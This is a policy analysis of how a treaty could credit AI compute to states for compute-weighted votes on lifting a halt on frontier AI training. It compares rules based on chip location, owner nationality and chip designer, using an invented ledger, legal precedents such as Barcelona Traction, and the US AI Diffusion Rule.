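# How to credit privately owned and offshore AI compute to states when it decides their votes

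## Why states would disagree about whose compute it is

In writing on AI policy, compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI systems, and the word often stands for the chips themselves. Training one of the most capable systems takes many thousands of these chips, wired together in data centres. The chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers, so a government has a fair chance of finding and counting them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) treats compute as a means of governing AI, and other writers have drafted treaties based on it.

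Some of those drafts would impose a halt, which is an agreed international stop on training the most capable AI systems. One way to decide whether to lift it later is to let states vote, with each vote weighted in proportion to the compute the state holds. But companies own most of the world's compute, and they keep part of it outside their home countries. Such a treaty would therefore need an attribution rule, which credits each chip to a state. With the same stock of chips, the United States could end the halt alone under some rules but would need other states' votes under others.

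### Counting chips and weighting votes

Chips differ widely in speed, so a count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The paper also expresses it as a score, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, or 990 × 16 = 15,840. The multiplication keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers, since 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers also come to 15,840. A chip that scores three times as much counts as 3 H100e. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

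The unit measures only peak speed. Memory also matters for training, but Scher and colleagues leave it out because they judge it less important than speed. An idle chip counts as much as a busy one, which is convenient for inspectors but may be a drawback for anyone who thinks votes should follow actual use.

A state's voting weight is its share of all the votes. In an ordinary assembly every state has the same weight, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to members with larger financial stakes, called quotas. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the Fund's Board of Governors, every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (the Fund's own reserve unit) of its quota. A purely compute-weighted vote would drop the basic votes and replace the quota with compute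 measured in H100e.

Why would anyone want one? Mostly because of who has to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a halt without the big holders of chips is hardly a halt. Big holders tend to like weighted votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the International Seabed Authority as a warning: it would not accept weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. (The overview is informal; its author calls it rough and drew much of it from conversations with language models.)

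Compute also has the advantage of being easy to quantify. According to Forethought's overview, weighted voting suited the international commodity organisations that adopted it after the First World War because their functions were narrow and exports and imports were an obvious yardstick. An agreement whose main business is to keep chips away from certain training runs is similarly narrow. World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) makes a related case for basing regulation on compute, because carbon markets worked from a measurable quantity and AI has an even better one. Neither comparison settles who should vote, since something easy to measure can still be a poor basis for political power.

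There are serious objections to weighting votes by compute. A halt is meant to calm a race for compute, but this rule would reward states with political power for owning more of it. States with no data centres would bear the risk of a bad decision to resume training without having any say in it. Institutions that weight votes by money offer some evidence of whom such rules favour. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, reports that around 70% of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7 group of rich democracies, and finds no such pattern at the United Nations. The finding applies only loosely here, because lending money is different from guarding against a dangerous technology. Still, a state that expects others always to outvote it has little reason to open its data centres to them. A treaty could reduce the imbalance with basic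 votes, as the IMF does, or by requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of the weighted vote.

### How far real proposals go

No adopted treaty weights votes by compute, and no published proposal for a halt is known to do so, though there are many proposals and a clause in an annex could have been missed. The case for the idea therefore has to rest on its own arithmetic and on rules borrowed from older institutions.

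In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants superintelligence stopped, published Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a halt. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to any proactive decision, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Other parties could send recommendations, which the Council could ignore. The technical body's head could change the training limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

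China's veto would equal America's however much compute each had in its data centres, and a country with a tenth of the world's chips would have no formal vote, just like a country with none. Compute could still affect which states join the Council. The proposal leaves membership to negotiation, with the expectation that states with particular leverage over AI development may join.

The same draft illustrates why attribution is harder for votes than for duties. It requires each party to ensure that large clusters of chips "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities open to inspection, but "jurisdiction" isn't among the twenty terms it defines. That may do little harm for a duty. If an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, both governments can be answerable for it, and oversight by both is better than oversight by one. But voting weights have to add up to 100%, so if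 both governments claim the data centre, someone has to choose between them or split the credit. The draft's registration rules wouldn't help much. Parties must register the location, type and quantity of their chips, with serial numbers where available, but the required entries don't include the owner.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the same gap. It has states report the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware, and it would let a future international agency lift the moratorium once the agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the articles on the agency set no voting rule.

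Other writers would not leave the decision to a vote of states. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a treaty in which the pause begins when AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants the pace of frontier AI to be set by a citizens' assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

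The voting scheme most similar to compute weighting comes from a plan to build advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a halt. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models a joint project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States gets 52%, enough to carry ordinary decisions. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Companies may buy shares, but only countries may vote, so privately owned shares carry no votes. Applying the same approach to compute would exclude most of the world's chips and base the weights on the minority that governments own.

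No government is known to have taken a position on how to attribute compute for voting, so any account of what a state would want must be inferred from its interests. Governments are a long way from adopting voting based on compute. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American president's science adviser rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. That month 20 countries and the European Union called on the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*; the two have agreed instead to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

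### Who does what around one data centre

A chip has a legal owner, but it can't compute anything without the cooperation of several other parties. At a hypothetical site in a Gulf state, a local development company owns the land and leases it out. The national utility supplies the power and could cut it off. An American hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft) has bought and imported the chips, perhaps through a local subsidiary. A separate operator may run the building, maintain the machines, control who can log in and sell the computing time. The tenant, perhaps a European AI developer, rents several thousand chips for a few months and decides what they compute.

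All of these depend on the companies that the chips came from. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC, which Scher and colleagues call the leading manufacturer of AI chips, made them in Taiwan. Further back in the supply chain, the most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML, which depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, as Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* points out. The article is by members of a research group that wants to enforce a pause through the chip supply.

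Each party gives some government an argument. The landowner and the utility are under the authority of the host state, where the data centre stands. The company that owns the chips gives a claim to the owner state, whose nationality it has, but that state is harder to identify when a parent in one country holds the chips through a subsidiary in another. The tenant gives a claim to the user state. The origin state could be the chip designer's, which for this imaginary site is the United States, or the manufacturer's, which is Taiwan. The operator is hard to place because it handles the machines every day but may have the same nationality as the owner, the tenant or neither.

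States would often have little to argue about. When Google runs its own models on chips it designed, in its own data centre in Iowa, every role except manufacturing links the compute to the United States. States are more likely to disagree about offshore compute, which a company from one state owns and keeps in another, and about rented compute.

### An invented ledger of 1,000 units

Some made-up numbers show how much the choice can matter. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute, each representing the same large number of H100e. Real proportions could come from a source such as the research institute Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips.

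The United States hosts 600 units, all owned by American companies. A Gulf state hosts 100, of which American companies own 80 and local companies own 20. China hosts 150, all Chinese-owned. The remaining states together host 150, half American-owned and half locally owned. American companies designed all the chips except 60 Chinese-designed units in China.

Crediting each unit to the state where it sits is a matter of reading off the totals. To credit units to the owner's state, move the 80 American-owned units in the Gulf and the 75 elsewhere into the American column, which makes 600 + 80 + 75 = 755. Crediting by the designer's state gives America everything but the 60 Chinese-designed units, or 940. As percentages of all votes:

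| Attribution rule | United States | Gulf state | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Nationality of the owner | 75.5 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Nationality of the designer | 94 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If the halt continues until two-thirds of the votes favour lifting it, lifting it takes 667 units. When compute is credited by location, the United States is 67 units short and needs another state's support. When it is credited by owner or by designer, the United States can lift the halt alone, even if every other state objects.

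The Gulf state has the most obvious grievance, because its weight falls from 10% to 2% to nothing even though no chip has moved. How its 80 American-owned units are credited is also enough to decide who controls the halt. If those units are credited to the United States and every other unit stays with its host, the United States has 680 units, more than two-thirds of the total.

China has 15% of the votes whether the treaty counts compute by location or by owner, but the choice still affects its power. By location, China can supply the missing votes or withhold them, and together with the Gulf state and the others it holds 40%, enough to block a decision. By owner, the same group holds 24.5% and can block nothing, so China's 15% becomes worthless because of how the rule treats chips in other countries. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* draws the same distinction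 for the IMF, between a member's weight on paper and its power to change a result.

The location rule also favours the Gulf state. With 10%, it can give the United States a majority just as China can with 15%, and it may well be easier to persuade. The "others" would have less influence than their 15% suggests unless they voted as a bloc, because many of them might be too small to supply the missing votes alone.

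How much the attribution rule matters depends on the voting threshold. At a simple majority, the United States could lift the halt alone under all three rules, so the choice of rule wouldn't affect the outcome. IMF decisions need 50%, 70% or 85% of the weighted votes, according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), a study of voting power in the Fund. At 85%, the United States would need partners under the ownership rule too, and could act alone only if compute were counted by designer. Negotiators who couldn't agree on an attribution rule might find it easier to bargain over the threshold.

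States would also have to settle what happens if nobody can get enough votes. The ledger assumes that the halt stays in force until states lift it. If the halt instead expired unless two-thirds of the votes favored renewal, any state with more than a third of the votes could end it by refusing to renew it. The United States has well over a third under every rule in the table, so the location rule would no longer protect anyone.

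## Counting compute where the chips sit

The simplest attribution rule credits each chip to the state that hosts it. Of the three rules applied to the invented ledger, only this one gives the United States less than two-thirds of the votes. Nobody seems to have proposed it for voting, so the case for it has to rest on the law of jurisdiction and on the work of researchers who measure national compute by location for other purposes.

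### Why the host has a strong claim

Under international law's territorial principle, a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) says that states commonly invoke this principle for data centres. A location rule for dividing votes relies only on where the conduct occurs. An AI system trained in Texas could have substantial effects everywhere, so counting effects could give every state a claim to the same chips.

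Other states may have legal claims too, such as the home state of the company that runs the site, but the host's claim is the easiest to enforce because the host can send its own officials to the building. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and say that small states have it as well as large ones. A government that applies its laws to computers abroad may struggle to enforce them, and other states may object.

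A host government can also refuse permits, cut the power or keep foreign staff out of the country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on where companies build data centres, says that officials in the United Arab Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. It argues that a government can regulate, inspect and bargain with a company more easily if the company has sunk capital into its territory than if it serves the country from another continent. For a halt, this is probably the best argument for the location rule. International inspectors need the host's permission to enter, so the rule gives votes to the governments whose cooperation is needed at each site.

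Hosts also bear local burdens. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu point out in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that policies to attract data centres increase the use of energy, water and land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a gas plant Google is building for a data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Some hosts also face military risks. Iran's armed forces, for example, have publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates. But these burdens are a better argument for taxes or compensation than for votes on a danger that everyone shares.

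Counting compute by location is attractive in practice because each building has one location, which stays the same even if ownership changes quickly. Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026.

Even so, states don't always agree on whose territory a building is on. Lehdonvirta and colleagues list Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from mainland China in their data. A treaty that included China could hardly do the same without a dispute. Taiwan and Hong Kong together had four of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips that the team found worldwide in 2023, so the dispute would be awkward but would probably affect few votes.

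### The Oxford census

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips power them. These levels match the three rules in the ledger. They find that a country's sovereignty varies with the level, and that the most relevant level depends on what a government wants to achieve, but they don't propose a voting rule.

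The evidence comes from a census of nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. They are Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the smaller European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The census counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres in one area. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, have AI chips. Twenty-four countries have chips suitable for training AI systems, and the other nine have only chips suited to running finished ones. The United States has 26 of the 132 regions, China has 22 and the European Union has 27.

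Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025 and the EU's at less than 5%. Giving one vote to each region with AI chips would badly misrepresent this distribution, because the United States and the EU would each have about 20% of the votes and China 17%.

The two sets of numbers differ so much because the census records which types of chip customers can rent in a region, not how many chips are there. Cloud providers keep the quantities secret. For the earlier version of the census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from the largest cloud companies, and none could or would give a figure. The experts generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

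Sites can also differ greatly in size. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The census covers only public clouds, whose services any customer can rent, so it leaves out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies build for their own use. The census is a good guide to which countries host cloud compute for AI, but a treaty couldn't base voting weights on it.

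### Estimates of computing power by country

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured computing power instead of counting regions. They compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and added up the peak speed of the chips in each, which is close to counting H100 equivalents (H100e). In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though the researchers think the distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

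Those shares are now out of date, because the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months. For the newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production. It found that 72% of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower Chinese share doesn't show that China has fallen behind since 2025. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In a separate report from April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute.

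These estimates are a problem for the location rule. In the invented ledger, the United States hosts only 60% of the compute. If its actual share is 72%, it could lift the halt alone even under the location rule, which is the least favourable to it.

With a higher threshold, the United States would need partners again, but not necessarily China. At 85%, the highest threshold the IMF uses, it would need another 13 points. It could get them without China, because the remaining hosts have about 18 between them. China might still prefer the location rule to the alternatives, but on these figures the rule wouldn't give it a veto.

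### Hosts that supply only land and electricity

One objection to counting compute where the chips sit is that a country could gain votes for a data centre when it supplied little more than the site and the power. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and its price is similar around the world. An American company could bring the chips, software and senior staff. The host wouldn't automatically control the models trained there, and would depend on foreign suppliers for new hardware.

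In the passage that ITPro quotes, Hawkins and colleagues also say that location alone isn't enough for the highest form of sovereignty, which they reserve for countries where domestically owned cloud companies run the data centres. In their census, those are the United States, China and a handful of European countries. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government with a claim to legal jurisdiction over a data centre doesn't necessarily control it, because control also depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

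A defender of the location rule can answer that the votes reflect the host's ability to shut the data centre down, which doesn't require any skill in making chips, rather than its contribution to the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country real leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. The comparison overstates hosts' leverage a little, because an oil exporter usually owns its oil, whereas a host that seized a foreign data centre would have machines that age quickly and might find nobody willing to sell it replacements.

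The reply works well for decisions to keep a halt but less well for decisions to end one. A host can stop a training run by cutting the power, but it usually can't carry one out without the company. Yet under the location rule, its votes would count as much towards restarting training as towards preventing it. A treaty could instead give hosts a say over inspections and shutdowns at their own sites, and base the vote to lift the halt on something other than location.

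### Moving chips to move votes

If a state's votes depend on how many chips are located there, a company that wants the halt lifted could put its chips in countries that agree with it. AI companies have an obvious motive to do this, since a halt stops some of their most important work.

But many moves would achieve nothing. If American companies in the ledger shifted 50 units from Iowa to the Gulf, the United States would drop to 55% of the votes and the Gulf state would rise to 15%, leaving their total at 70%. A move only helps if it takes votes away from a state that would have voted the other way. For example, American companies keep 75 units in the "other" states. If they brought 67 of them home, the United States would have 667 units and could lift the halt alone.

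Shifting votes like this would be a huge undertaking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100e, so one percentage point of the vote is 171,000 H100e. That is most of the original Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. The company would also need a data centre for the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, not counting the early work on land and planning. They also calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, so a company would lose a lot of money by leaving chips idle while it waited for a site in a friendlier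 country.

That is a good reply to the idea of companies shipping installed chips around the world, but they could achieve the same result more cheaply by choosing where to put new ones. According to Stanford HAI, global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued during a halt, about 70% of compute a year later would be new, and voting weights would depend mostly on where companies had installed it. Companies also replace their chips and servers every three to six years, and could put the replacements elsewhere. Governments that wanted more votes could compete for the chips by offering quick access to power, which matters most to developers in the Carnegie model.

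To discourage relocation, defenders of the location rule would do better to rely on the treaty's wording than on the cost of moving. The treaty could fix voting weights as of a date before the negotiations began, or average each country's compute over several years so that a sudden move changed little. But fixed weights would be unfair to countries that built their data centres later, and an average would only slow down a company that was prepared to wait.

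### Hosts with both American and Chinese providers

Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese cloud providers. Under the location rule, all the chips they keep there would count toward Malaysia's vote, even though the companies' home governments might want opposite outcomes.

Few countries seem to host both American and Chinese data centre operators. Richardson and colleagues found only five in their data on 775 projects outside the United States: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The list is probably too short, because Malaysia isn't on it, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers couldn't identify any operator for 53% of the projects.

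Both powers might pressure the host through their companies. Cloud providers have to obey their home countries' laws as well as the host's, and some home-country laws apply abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the American Cloud Act of 2018, which lets law enforcement agencies demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and say that China's National Intelligence Law may have similar reach. Either government might also encourage its companies to leave if Malaysia voted against that government's wishes.

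Yet the location rule is also easiest to defend for mixed hosts such as Malaysia. Malaysian authority applies equally to American and Chinese data centres, so nobody has to sort the country's chips by company before counting them. Having both may even make Malaysia more independent, because if one side threatens to leave, the other will still be there.

A more awkward problem is that some chips may not stay in Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If a treaty relied on import records, Malaysia could receive votes for chips running in China. Supporters of counting compute by territory would answer that the treaty should count chips installed in data centres, not chips that have cleared customs. They would be right,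 but that would require inspecting the data centres.

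## Counting compute by the nationality of its owner

If a treaty credited chips to the home state of the company that owns them, Malaysia's import records would matter much less. An American company's chips would count for the United States whether they were in Malaysia or Iowa, and the company couldn't change anyone's votes by moving them. Nobody seems to advocate this rule as a basis for voting, either. But governments already claim authority over their companies' conduct abroad, and in January 2025 the United States issued an export rule that counted AI chips partly by where their owner was headquartered.

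### Why the owner state has a claim

Under the nationality principle, a state may exercise jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act in another country. Richardson and colleagues say governments invoke it less often than the territorial principle. It is still part of the legal basis for the American CLOUD Act and similar Chinese laws. A government that can demand data from a company's foreign servers might also order the company to stop a training run on them. It wouldn't have to send anyone abroad, because the company's executives and much of its money are within reach at home.

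A host state can usually stop a training run but not start one. The company's management can do both, so the owner state can influence both decisions. If the vote is about whether to resume training, there is a good case for giving the vote to the governments whose companies would do the training and that could forbid it.

The rule could also make a halt easier to enforce. Richardson and colleagues, citing earlier work on cloud companies, suggest that data centre operators could record how AI companies use compute, check whether those companies keep their commitments, and enforce regulations. A government that imposed these duties on a few large domestic operators could cover their sites in dozens of countries.

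This argument is weaker when the owner rents out its chips, because the tenant may then be the one deciding whether to train a model. Richardson and colleagues also expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host governments.

Crediting compute to the owner state also creates a political difficulty. In the invented ledger, it gives the United States 75.5% of the votes, enough to end the halt alone. A defender could say that these votes only reflect power the United States already has, since it could restart training anyway by leaving the treaty. Even if that is true, other states would have little reason to care about the vote.

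### Four tests of a company's nationality

A company's nationality depends on the test used. The simplest test is incorporation, which assigns the company to the state under whose law it was formed. A headquarters test assigns it to the state from which its managers run it. An ultimate-parent test uses the nationality of the company at the top of the ownership chain. The most ambitious test uses the nationality of the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately gains from the chips and controls them, regardless of who is named on the record.

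Suppose an Irish-registered company with its head office in Dubai owns chips in a Gulf data centre. An American company owns all its shares, and investors from 40 countries own the American company. The incorporation test credits the chips to Ireland, the headquarters test to the Emirates and the ultimate-parent test to the United States. A beneficial-owner test might divide them among the 40 countries, or credit them all to the United States because no single investor controls the American company.

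In the ledger, American companies own 155 units outside the United States. The table's figure of 75.5% counts all of them as American, as an ultimate-parent test would. But if local subsidiaries owned all 155 and the treaty assigned nationality by place of incorporation, the United States would have 60%, the same share as when compute is counted by location. It would lose its power to lift the halt alone once local subsidiaries owned 89 of those units, since 755 − 89 = 666, one short of the 667 it needs. The choice of nationality test could therefore matter as much as the choice between owners and hosts.

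### The Barcelona Traction case

The best-known judgment on the nationality of companies is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. Its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. A Spanish court declared the holding company bankrupt in 1948, and in 1952 the bankruptcy trustees sold its subsidiaries to a new Spanish company. Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held 88% of the shares.

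The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. The alleged wrong was to a Canadian company, so the right to bring a claim belonged to Canada. Under the traditional rule, a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some states also required a company to have its management or centre of control in their territory, or a large proportion of its shareholders among their nationals, but found that no single test of a "genuine connection" was generally accepted.

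The judgment gives only limited support to a test based on incorporation alone. The judges pointed out that Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada, held board meetings there for many years and remained under Canadian law for more than half a century. Belgium and Spain also agreed that the company was Canadian. A company that existed only as an entry in a tax haven's register would have been a much harder case.

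Two of the International Court of Justice's reasons for not looking through a company to its shareholders are relevant to compute. It would be hard to distinguish fairly between an owner of 1% of the shares and an owner of 90%, since each could ask their own government to bring a claim. And shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so rival claims could cause confusion. The first problem is less serious for votes, because a treaty could divide a company's votes among states in proportion to their nationals' shares. The second is probably worse, since inspectors would have to trace the owners of shares that trade every day.

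Even finding the true shareholders can be difficult. During the Second World War, Barcelona Traction's investors transferred large blocks of shares to American nominees to protect the shares in case Belgium was invaded. Belgium argued that Belgians were still the real owners, while Spain argued that the nominees were. The Court decided the case without settling this, but states applying a treaty based on beneficial ownership would have to settle many such disputes.

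The judgment also allows exceptions. National courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal existence, or "lift the corporate veil", to prevent fraud or stop someone evading an obligation. The judges accepted that international law could do the same in special circumstances. Governments had already done it in both world wars to find enemy property hidden behind companies. A treaty could similarly accept a company's registered nationality unless somebody had arranged it to gain votes.

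All this concerns diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring claims on behalf of its nationals, and doesn't establish who can command a company or who should vote on its behalf. The facts of the case count against the view that control rests with headquarters. After the bankruptcy ruling, Spanish officials dismissed the managers of two subsidiaries and appointed Spanish directors. The trustees later obtained decisions that cancelled subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain and moved two head offices from Toronto to Barcelona. A host state that did the same to a foreign data centre company could gain the company's votes under a headquarters test, unless the treaty barred recognition of the seizure.

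### American operators in other countries

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much foreign compute the United States could claim through its companies, looking at data centres in general. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about projects in each of 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. They listed 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

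American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects by number and 5% by value, including projects in China. The researchers use investment as a stand-in for compute because chip counts aren't public for most projects.

They then combined the result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, the United States could have some claim to 54 + (46 × 0.48), or about 76% of the total. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead of 48% raises this to 80%.

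Those totals depend heavily on the data and method used. Replacing Synergy's 54% with Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute is in the United States would bring the American total to about 88%. With another 10% in China, only 2% would be left for every other country's operators, which is hard to believe. The likely problem is that the list of projects is a poor guide to compute outside the United States. It ends in 2024, includes planned projects, some of which may never have received chips, and probably misses a lot in China. Projects with no known operator also account for 36% of the investment. If the researchers had left them out, the American share of the investment would have been about 75% instead of 48%.

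The bigger limitation for an ownership rule is that the study measures operators, which may not own the chips. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. An American company that ran a government's supercomputer would count, but an American investor who bought the machines for a local operator would not. The study is good evidence that American companies are present in many foreign data centres, but its 48% figure is not the share of foreign compute that Americans own.

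### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, and no newer estimate seems to be available.

The researchers start with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have sold. They divide these among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. Because many of these numbers are uncertain, they run simulations that vary the total number of chips and each buyer's share, and report the median result. Sales are usually recorded when the chips reach the seller's immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, so some chips may not be running yet.

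According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of these come from chips Google designs for itself, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100e, which is more than the estimated holdings of all Chinese companies combined, at just over 5% of the total. Governments would probably not accept that much uncertainty in a count of votes, though it is tolerable in research.

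The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's separate estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise it to between 8% and 9%, close to China's 10% share when compute is counted by location. The choice between the two rules may make little direct difference to China's weight, since most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

The estimate suggests that an ownership rule would make a two-thirds threshold meaningless for the United States, because the five hyperscalers already exceed it. To meet an 85% threshold, the United States would need another 14 points from other American companies. About 24% of the world's compute belongs neither to the hyperscalers nor to Chinese companies. Some of it belongs to American companies such as CoreWeave and xAI, but there is no complete breakdown by nationality, so it isn't clear whether the United States could reach 85%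 alone.

The data also don't yet allow a chip-by-chip comparison of the two rules, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't record where each company keeps its chips. It does note that American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

### Headquarters and location in the AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing to a working precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on both the chips' destination and their owner's nationality.

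The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, formed a favoured group. A company in Germany could generally buy chips without a licence, but only if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the group. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reason to look at parents, because public reports had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and a test based on where the buyer was incorporated would have missed them.

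The rule measured chips by the same score that Scher and colleagues use for their treaty, so its limits are easy to convert to H100e. Dividing by 15,840, the score of one H100, gives these approximate figures:

| Owner of the chips | What the rule limited | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company from the favoured group with "universal" approval | Share of its compute outside the group | 25% in total, 7% in any one country |
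| American company with "universal" approval | Share of its compute outside the United States | 50%, as well as the limits above |
| Company with "national" approval | Its compute in each approved country | 40,000 H100e in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Buyers without either approval | Their combined compute in each country outside the group | 50,000 H100e for 2025–27 |

The percentages applied to all the compute owned by a company, its subsidiaries and its parents. An American company with 1 million H100e in total could have kept up to 500,000 outside the United States. Of those, up to 250,000 could have been outside the favoured group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as the Emirates. The 50,000 limit covered only buyers without special approval, so one American company could have had more compute in the Emirates than all those buyers combined.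 The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that governments could double the 50,000 limit by signing an agreement with the United States.

The rule shows that a government can define a company's nationality precisely enough to regulate its chips. When the owner and operator were different companies, the owner had to apply for approval and the operator needed approval too. This works for permissions because two companies can both need one, but it doesn't help decide which of their governments gets the vote. The United States also wrote the definitions alone, whereas a treaty would need other states to accept them.

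The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its officers not to enforce the rule, and said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Countries that host a lot of foreign-owned compute might resent an ownership-based vote for much the same reason.

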